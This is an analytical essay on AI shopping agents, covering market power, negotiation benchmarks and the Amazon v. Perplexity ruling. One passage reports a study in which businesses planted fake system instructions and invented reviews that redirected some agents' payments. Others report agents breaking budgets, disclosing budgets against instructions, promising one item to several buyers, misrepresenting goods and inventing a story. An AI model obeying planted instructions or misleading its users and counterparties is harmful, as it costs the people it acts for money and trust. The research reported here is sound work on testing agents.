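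By spring, payment on merchants' own sites was replacing ChatGPT's checkout, according to The Keyword. Walmart had reportedly found that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than after following a link to its website. A company that can't persuade people to use its checkout has little power to charge for it. But this was an early product, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that people trust to buy for them.

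### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor and colleagues want AI developers to build agent advocates, which the user controls and which act only in her interests. An advocate could run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform sees everything it does. It could read a shop's pages for her without exposing her to tracking and targeted advertisements. If she and a hotel each had an agent to represent them, they would depend less on an intermediary that profits from both. They would still need some service to find each other, but an advocate could monitor that service for bias and switch to another.

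An advocate could also weaken network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. For example, people stay with a messaging app they dislike because their friends use it. An advocate could set up one group chat across several apps, so nobody would have to persuade their friends to switch.

The proposal needs much more than well-designed software. The last column of the table is partly inference because the authors do not give a budget.

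| Requirement | Purpose | Who might provide or pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable open models | Developers can run and adapt them without depending on a platform's permission | Governments, through public AI research, alongside companies that release models |
| Affordable computing power | The best models are too large for most people's devices | Governments and users |
| Credentials | Show what an agent can do and who answers for it | Developers, perhaps under public rules |
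| Open protocols | Let agents from different companies deal with each other | Standards bodies and industry |
| Clearinghouses | Check transactions for fraud and collusion, and offer redress | Probably users and merchants, through fees |
| Competition rules | Stop platforms from blocking advocates, and let users take their data with them | Regulators |

Clearinghouses could become powerful platforms themselves. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this, because a clearinghouse would do one job whereas a platform combines many. But one job may be enough, since card networks mostly just move payments and can still impose rules on almost every shop that takes cards.

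Paying for the agent itself may be even harder. Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a complex task costs an average of $1.20 to run in 2026. At that price, ten such tasks a week would cost about $620 a year. A company that sells advertising can offer its agent for free, which most people seem to prefer. In March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 was paying. An advocate could pay for itself if merchants shared the commission they saved with customers who came to them directly, but many merchants might prefer to keep it.

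Kapoor and colleagues accept that the idea faces serious obstacles. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. A company that builds an advocate may later find that it can earn more by selling access to its users. Earlier attempts to take control of the internet away from large companies have also often failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a single company can start building advocates without waiting for others. Their reason is that agents can work across existing services, which is true only if those services give the agents access.

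They see platform agents and advocates as two ends of a scale, and would like agents to move towards the advocate end. This seems more realistic than expecting pure advocates to replace what people use now. An agent that runs on a company's servers but accepts no advertising, discloses its partnerships and lets users export their data would remove several mechanisms that worry critics. It would also need far less public money than a pure advocate.

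### What competition authorities have found

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is the most detailed official source on market concentration. It cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 per cent of the worldwide market for AI agents in May 2026. The authority counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as agents, so this is not a share of purchases. People in France could not yet buy through an agent when the authority completed its inquiry.

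According to the authority, a new company can enter the market fairly easily by building an agent on someone else's model, but to grow it has to reach users, obtain good data and pay a computing bill that rises with every task. OpenAI and Anthropic grew without owning an operating system or an office suite. ChatGPT lost its majority of the market for the first time in 2026, according to a June press report that the authority cites. So far, it seems to have lost much of that share to other very large companies.

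Merchants do not yet depend on agents. In France, agents send online shops less than 5 per cent of their traffic, though some companies told the authority that this could approach 25 per cent by 2030. Those companies are interested parties, and their forecast is for visits, which may not lead to sales. The authority also notes that people had the same fears about search engines and price-comparison sites. In the first half of 2024, French online shops still received about 48 per cent of their traffic directly and 39 per cent from unpaid search results.

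In the opinion, the authority does not accuse any company of breaking the law. It asks regulators to watch how agents rank offers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and which AI companies the big platforms invest in. It also calls for open standards and for letting users move their data to another agent. It would rather apply existing rules and issue guidance than wait for new legislation.

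Regulators have already intervened in a case that raises one of the critics' main worries, that a company can use a popular service to promote its own agent and keep rivals out. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that excluded rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them. According to PPC Land, the European Commission found in April 2026 that the fees Meta had introduced in place of the ban had the same practical effect. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' access while it continues to investigate. Both orders are interim measures and do not settle whether Meta broke the law.

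British regulators have concentrated on preparing for personal agents. In *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the DRCF, a forum of the competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators, sets out how existing law applies. When Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), said such products had "the potential to transform markets". But its statement dealt with consumer protection and made no finding about Meta's market power.

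### Where the two views make different predictions

Both views could turn out partly right. Agents might weaken Amazon by helping people shop elsewhere, while turning Meta or OpenAI into a new gatekeeper. The total that all intermediaries take between buyer and seller, including advertising, is therefore a better test of the hopeful view than Amazon's fees alone. On the hopeful view, this total should fall as agents spread, whereas critics expect agents' owners to take what marketplaces lose, and perhaps more.

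OpenAI's abandoned 4 per cent fee is only weak evidence for the hopeful view, because companies often keep a new service cheap until people rely on it. One company told the Autorité de la concurrence that it expected this to happen with the agents now included free in office software. Once rivals have gone, it said, the owners could sell the agents separately at very high prices.

The views also differ on who will supply the agents. If switching is as easy as the hopeful economists expect, a small company with a better agent should be able to win users quickly. If defaults and data matter more, the winners should be companies that already own phones, messaging apps or shops. Muse's rise to more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network, within three months of its launch, is consistent with both views. The early leaders' positions were clearly not secure, but Muse's owner also runs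 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which have billions of users. A similar rise by a company without such an audience would be much better evidence for the hopeful view.

The two views also differ on how people will use agents. The French authority found that people often use several, which limits any one company's power over them. But most people today use agents to ask questions, and asking two chatbots the same question takes little effort. Few people will want to give two agents access to their email and bank card. Critics would expect users to settle on one agent as it takes on more tasks that need such access, whereas the hopeful view depends on them continuing to switch.

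Finally, the critics predict that an agent's owner will affect what its users buy. Researchers could test this by giving agents from several companies the same request and budget and comparing the sellers they choose. The agents should mostly find similar bargains if competition works; otherwise, each should favour its owner's marketplace or the merchants that pay its owner. The French experiment came close to such a test, but its agents bought nothing, and it instead recorded which websites they consulted and cited.

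## Whether agents get their users the deal they asked for

An agent that favours nobody can still get its user a bad deal. It can break the user's mandate, carry it out badly, or follow it faithfully and lose to a better negotiator. The rule that binds users to their agents' deals is easier to defend if all three failures are rare. Researchers have tested for them mostly in simulated markets, where the researchers know each side's limits and nobody loses real money.

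### One bargain in numbers

A reservation price is the worst price at which someone would still rather deal than walk away. Suppose a seller would accept $40 or more for a used camera and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price between those limits leaves both better off, and they share a total gain of $20. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with the same two limits in an invented currency.

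| Outcome | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good agents split the gain | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| The seller's agent is the stronger bargainer | $56 | $16 | $4 |
| The buyer's agent breaks her limit | $63 | $23 | −$3 |
| The buyer's agent buys a camera that doesn't fit her lenses and is worth only $10 to her | $50 | $10 | −$40 |

A buyer who pays $56 is still better off than she would be without the camera, so she has little reason to complain. But an agent as good as the seller's would have saved her $6. She loses the most if her agent buys the camera that doesn't fit her lenses, even at a fair price. If the agents haggle until time runs out, both sides lose their share of the $20.

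### Keeping to a limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, ran an early test with nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The goods were 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the list price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the list price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

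Most agents usually kept to the budget. GPT-4o-mini overspent in 0.4 per cent of cases and o3 in 2.7 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8 per cent. All the overspending fell on users whose budgets were below the list price. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B also accepted prices below cost in 7.9 per cent of cases. Some weaker buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its final price.

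Those models are now old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares three generations of models on a harder task, in 9,840 negotiations between agents. A shop knows whether demand for a product is high or low, but its supplier does not. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier 30 to make, and the shop sells it for 60. Both agents are instructed to reject any contract that would lose them money, but they have to work out for themselves which contracts would. For example, a shop that expects to sell about 40 units might agree to buy 60 units for 2,700. It can expect to take in at most 2,400, and so to lose at least 300.

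Liang and Xu found that one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2 per cent of older models' negotiations, a group that included GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 0.6 per cent for a middle group and zero for the strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. All the models played the same game, so this is good evidence that newer agents keep to their limits better.

The researchers also compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which describes what two fully rational bargainers would do if each revised its beliefs correctly after every offer. Such bargainers would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The models took about three rounds, but reached agreement 99 per cent of the time and realised 95 per cent of the possible gain. If each extra round reduces the value of a deal, the agents lose about a third of the gain. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, since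 a round between two agents takes only seconds.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, a test in which a simulator plays the other side. The researchers know the simulator's hidden limit and how it responds, so they can attribute a bad result to the agent. They gave each of 13 agents the same 1,800 bargains. In a third of these, no price suited both sides, and only Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal in any such case, doing so 0.17 per cent of the time. Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, committed no critical violations, which include broken limits, invalid moves and prices outside the permitted range. The highest rate for any agent was 2.06 per cent.

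Agents keep to a limit most easily when it is a single number. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit in the main test, but about a third of its deals lost money when Zhang and colleagues added resale values, delivery costs and overheads, which made profit depend on several numbers.

A user doesn't have to trust the model to do this arithmetic, because ordinary code can reject a deal that breaks a limit. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, and a signed spending limit does a similar job for payments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested a more general safeguard, a program that checks each message before the other agent receives it. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Together they could earn 400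 points if each took all of its preferred good, but only 300 if they split both goods equally.

The program rejected messages that broke the negotiation's rules, such as an offer made out of turn. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the average result rose only from 76 to 78 per cent of the possible points, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, fell from 15 percentage points to 8. With Llama 4 Scout, the average slipped from 84 to 83 per cent and the standard deviation fell from 7 points to 6. Checking therefore made the results more predictable without making them much better, as one would expect when a program mainly checks the form of an offer and not whether it serves the user. The experiment had only 30 trials per condition and included no frontier models, so it doesn't show how much such checks would help the best agents.

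### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines a different skill, choosing among many sellers. The team, mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might ask for a particular dish and live music, and an order had no value to her unless it met every requirement. When the researchers gave customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

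The agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

An agent that takes the first offer it receives leaves its user worse off when a better one arrives later, and the experiment suggests that this happens. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on a minimal reasoning setting). Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. In such a market, a restaurant may gain more from replying a second sooner than from charging less.

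The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some included fake system instructions that told agents whom to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the most aggressive fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, fake instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

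First offers can also influence the price. Ríos and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargain against a copy of itself 100 times, with the seller always opening. A high opening price usually led to a high final price. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that the final prices were in the same order as the opening ones. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because the researchers scaled both prices by the same pair of reservation prices (the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay). Sellers often opened at 50 whatever the item had cost them, even though the buyer would always have paid at least 60.

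Newer studies still find these effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price increase each marketing cue can offset, and reports that AI shopping agents strongly favour the options they see first. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a simulated market pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, although no rule required agents on that side to respond to it.

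Training may help agents get better deals. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compares two transcripts in which a seller's agent faces three buyers who all open between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued only the highest opening bidder and captured 1.5 per cent of the possible gain. An agent trained on such negotiations first asked all three buyers for $34.99. One raised its bid to $18, which suggested that it could pay more, and eventually paid $32.50. The trained agent captured 84.7 per cent of the gain. Two transcripts can't show how often training works.

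### Obeying the mandate badly

A generous budget can lead to a worse deal. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some older buyer agents paid more than the list price when their budgets allowed it. Often, the buyer's agent had revealed its budget when the seller's agent asked, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

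Across all the models, however, buyers with the largest budgets won discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Part of that gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't stay within it without a discount. The researchers also saw agents with large budgets accept an affordable price without trying for a lower one. If a mother tells her agent that she can spend $5,000 on a holiday, the agent may therefore treat that amount as a target. A signed mandate can hide her limit from the airline, but this helps little if the agent mentions it in conversation.

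*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that most tests give agents explicit limits such as a budget, whereas people may just describe themselves and what they want. The result then depends on how the agent interprets that description, so an agent could score perfectly on budget tests and still choose a hotel its user would dislike.

An agent can also get its user into trouble with other people. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents traded for 30 days, then gave 20 of the agents a new model and ran the market for another week. The marketplace did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so agents had to remember what they had promised. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tested, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They did so more often when given sales targets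 and deadlines.

Some of these deals went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller's agent had stated. Under ordinary instructions, this happened in 15.4 per cent of the deals the tested sellers agreed. The share rose to 33.4 per cent when the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, though those agents were doing what their users wanted. But a person who only asked her agent to sell a phone did not want it to accept $200 from one buyer and $210 from another. If the law binds her to both deals, she has to break one.

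The best evidence involving real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week, with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without asking anyone for approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees exchanged the goods afterward.

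One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly worked out what he liked, but it had no way to ask whether he needed another. Another agent made up a story about moving house while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. The story did no harm, but if an agent invented a fact about an item for sale, its user could face a legal claim like the one Air Canada lost over its chatbot.

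### What a weaker agent costs its user

Project Deal also measured what happens when one side has a better agent. Anthropic ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of those runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

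The participants did not seem to notice the price differences between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models. The company acknowledges that its estimates of the price differences may be too high if Opus found better opportunities.

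Zhu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with larger sums. Their baseline was bargaining between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the buyer's agent with a weaker model raised the price by 1 to 2 per cent, and replacing the seller's agent lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because its costs stay the same. Property dominates these averages, so they are a poor guide to everyday purchases. In the wider experiment, too, the seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. A shopper's price may therefore depend more on the shop's agent than on her own.

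Newer models still differ widely in how much of the gain they capture for their users. In TERMS-Bench, all but one of the agents made a deal at least 95 per cent of the time when one was possible, but Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 per cent of the gain on average, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52 per cent. In the $20 camera bargain, those shares would be about $13.90 and $10.40. GPT-4o-mini captured only 19 per cent, although it never broke a limit. A simple program that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining room with each offer captured 39 per cent.

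Choosing the most capable model may not be enough to get a user a good deal. Liang and Xu found that a model's maker was a better predictor of who would capture the gain from a deal than the model's general ability was. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer took on average 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model did poorly as a seller, keeping only 27 per cent against the other companies' best models. A user would need to know how an agent performs as a buyer or a seller, which general benchmarks do not measure.

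Tougher instructions may not help either. Some Project Deal participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on their prices or their chances of a sale. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, by contrast, how much each side would lose by waiting explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the gain was divided. The two results are compatible, because telling an agent to bargain hard does not change what it gains by holding out. But Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In a real negotiation, a seller's agent might not believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry.

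Most shops still have fixed prices, so a shopper with a weak agent pays the same as everyone else. The gap between strong and weak agents matters more where people or companies already haggle. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, many of which may have a weaker agent or none.

### Which failures each view of responsibility can handle

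The camera bargain shows where the three views on responsibility differ. The table lists what each view would probably imply, since no court has decided such a case.

| Failure | Whoever uses an agent is bound | Suppliers bear more of the losses | Signed permissions and payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $63 despite a $60 limit | The buyer pays, unless the seller could see the limit | The provider refunds the $3 | The wallet blocks the payment |
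| The agent buys a camera that doesn't fit her lenses | The buyer pays | The provider pays if it could easily have prevented the mistake | The purchase passes every check, unless she signed a limit on compatible models |
| The agent pays $56 when an equally good agent would have paid $50 | The buyer pays | The provider probably pays nothing | The purchase passes every check |

Exceeding a spending limit is becoming the least important of these failures. The best models rarely exceed a limit stated as a number, and payment software can block most of the remaining cases. This strengthens the argument for binding users to their agents' deals, but it also means that a system built around spending limits mainly prevents a mistake good agents seldom make.

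The first two views conflict most clearly when an agent obeys its mandate badly. The innocent seller of the camera can keep the money, so the question is whether the buyer can recover it from the provider. The provider should pay if it could have prevented the mistake more easily than anyone else, for example by making the agent ask about her lenses. A provider could also stop its agent from selling the same phone twice by keeping a simple list of promised items. The snowboard case is harder to decide, because the buyer could have mentioned in the interview that he already had one.

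None of the views deals well with a user whose agent is simply outbargained. The buyer's $6 loss is the seller's $6 gain, so a rule meant to minimise total losses has nothing to reduce. Her agent kept to its limit, and she is better off than before the deal. To make the provider pay, a court would have to decide how well an agent must bargain, and almost anyone without the best agent might then have a claim. She would also have to notice her loss, which the people in Project Deal generally did not.

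Disclosure would suit this problem better than compensation. TERMS-Bench already compares agents on identical bargains, and regulators could require providers to publish similar results, with buying and selling reported separately. Before choosing an agent, users could then see, for example, that it tends to capture half of the available gain while a rival captures two thirds.

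## Whether a platform may keep out its customers' agents

Even an agent that bargains well is of little use if shops refuse to deal with it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to keep its agent out, which led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether an agent may use a customer's account when the website's owner objects. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California and other western states, decided that Amazon's anti-hacking claims would probably fail, but it did not decide that Amazon must let agents in.

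### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer asks it to buy printer paper on Amazon. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction on what to do next. Her browser carries out the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon, so only her browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

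Amazon had objected to Perplexity's agents before Perplexity released Comet. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity agreed to stop using them on Amazon about a year before the lawsuit, then started again when Comet came out. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called the user-agent string. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same label as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

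Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the CFAA claim, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

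On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon during the lawsuit. She saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

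### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported Chesney's approach. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social media accounts together, and Facebook users shared their passwords with it. Facebook told the company to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the result as meaning that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users consent to it, and that a company that carries on after being told to stop breaks the CFAA. On that reasoning, a customer's permission would not protect Perplexity once Amazon had told it to stay away.

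The appeal judges avoided this result by first asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. They considered the Assistant, "however advanced", only a tool, so either the customer or Perplexity must have accessed the computers. They concluded that the customer had, because her browser communicated with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers did not.

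The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same basis. Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook. That court had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had gained access. The judges also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more than that extension, but again the company's servers did not contact the platform's directly.

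This distinction is fairly easy to apply, though somewhat artificial. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then uses to enter, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The court eventually saw Perplexity as more like a friend who looks at the customer's screen and tells her where to click, but Perplexity's customer does not click anything herself.

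Another reason the judges read the CFAA narrowly was that it is also a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused. If Amazon were right, customers might be committing a crime by using an AI browser in a shop that forbids it.

The California statute defines access more broadly, but the court thought that a claim under it still depended on who accessed a computer or caused the access. This part of the ruling is less convincing than the rest, because Perplexity's instructions arguably cause each request for a page. Perplexity had argued that automatically responding to its users' prompts was not intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026).

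To keep the injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that damages could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The court found this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade it either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

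On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to rehear the case. The lawsuit continues in the district court because the appeal judges only predicted who would win, based on the evidence so far. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The ruling rests on Perplexity's servers not contacting Amazon's directly, so Amazon could revive its anti-hacking claims by proving that they do. News outlets had reported no further ruling by early December.

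### Security, customer choice and advertising

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. It says a company that places orders with other businesses should do so openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. In its original complaint, Amazon argued that trespassing with software is as illegal as picking a lock, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*. It also says Comet puts customers' data at risk and interferes with recommendations Amazon has spent decades improving. When it asked for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against an agent's rogue actions, according to MLex (2026).

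The security argument is stronger than the evidence Amazon seems to have offered for it. A prompt injection could make an agent that is signed in to a shop order goods or reveal the customer's address. A shop that can't recognise agents can't block one with a known flaw while the provider fixes it. But this is a much stronger reason to make agents identify themselves and meet security standards than to exclude them all.

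Customers may also know little about what their agent does. On 27 November, two Californian users sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off its access to their history. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations. If they are true, Comet was doing much more than the users had agreed to.

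Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so a customer who is allowed to sign in and buy paper should be allowed to have software do it for her (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). It also accuses Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). In May 2026, Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026).

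Several civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, supported Perplexity in the appeal, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, supported Amazon. The case matters to both sides beyond shopping because a broad anti-hacking law could let any website decide which software its visitors use.

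Amazon may be worried about both security and advertising, and its treatment of agents that identify themselves helps show which matters more. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live information for ChatGPT and identifies itself when it visits (Modern Retail, 2025). Perplexity therefore had reason to expect that Amazon would exclude the Assistant even if it identified itself. Security alone doesn't explain Amazon's behaviour, which is consistent with its stated principle that the shop should decide whether to let an agent in.

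### Contracts, technical blocks and agents on a provider's servers

Amazon can still use its terms of service to regulate its customers' access, as the court confirmed in a footnote. Eric Goldman, a law professor, quotes the footnote in comments he added when he published McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on his blog. The terms bind the customer, so Amazon could close her account if she keeps sending an agent. She might lose her order history and any films she had bought there, which would probably deter her more than a lawsuit over printer paper.

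A contract claim against Perplexity is harder. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms or had wrongly induced customers to break them. But contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, probably did not break the CFAA by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. According to Ropes & Gray, the district court found later that year that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct.

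Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required proof that the defendant had damaged a computer system or impaired how it worked. One agent buying paper is very unlikely to do either, but a million agents checking prices all day might.

Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. As he interprets the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG helped them get around Ticketmaster's blocks by sending their requests through many internet addresses. He wonders whether Amazon might similarly win on other grounds. An AI company that helps its users get around a block would be in a weaker position than one that only supplies a browser.

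Amazon does not need to win a lawsuit to block agents. The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to serve the Assistant. Websites can list unwelcome programs in a file called robots.txt, though obeying it is voluntary. Digiday reports that Amazon used robots.txt in 2025 against bots from Meta, Google and others.

Amazon has since used more forceful methods. On 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from its new agent, Muse, Amazon began blocking Muse and warning its users that unauthorised agents violate the store's terms. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

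The court's reasoning also depends on where the agent runs. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Example | Does the company "access" the website? |
|---|---|---|
| An extension collects data that the website has already sent to the user's computer | BrandTotal | No |
| The company's servers send instructions, and the user's browser contacts the website | Comet | Probably not |
| The company uses customers' logins to act on the website directly | Power Ventures | Yes, though the court assumed this without much analysis |
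| The agent runs in a browser on its provider's servers | OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in 2025 | Undecided, but closer to Power Ventures |

The last design suits a user who wants her agent to work while her laptop is off, for example to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Comet's design has the best protection so far but is less convenient for such standing instructions. A customer who gives the same order to both kinds of agent may not know about the difference.

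### Why a tool's user need not bear its mistakes

The court did not decide whether a user is responsible for her agent's mistakes. If the Assistant orders 40 packs of paper instead of four, the order raises several legal questions, and the court answered only the first one in the table. The ruling could be read as making the customer responsible, because if the Assistant is her tool when it enters Amazon, it is presumably still her tool when it places the wrong order.

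| Question | What it depends on | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Who entered the system | The customer |
| Who must pay Amazon for the paper? | What the parties outwardly agreed | Usually the customer |
| Must Perplexity compensate her? | Whether it was careless or its product was defective, and what its terms exclude | Unclear without more facts |

With other tools, we accept that one party can control the tool while another is liable for it. A driver decides where her car goes, but the manufacturer may have to pay if the brakes fail. Calling an agent a tool could help an injured user, because it makes the agent look more like a product with a manufacturer. The EU's product liability directive already treats software as a product, though it would not cover the money the user wasted buying paper.

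The court's reasons don't easily apply to a customer seeking compensation from Perplexity either. The court wanted to avoid turning ordinary shoppers into criminals, and such a claim wouldn't do that. The judges also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort, the area of law that includes negligence.

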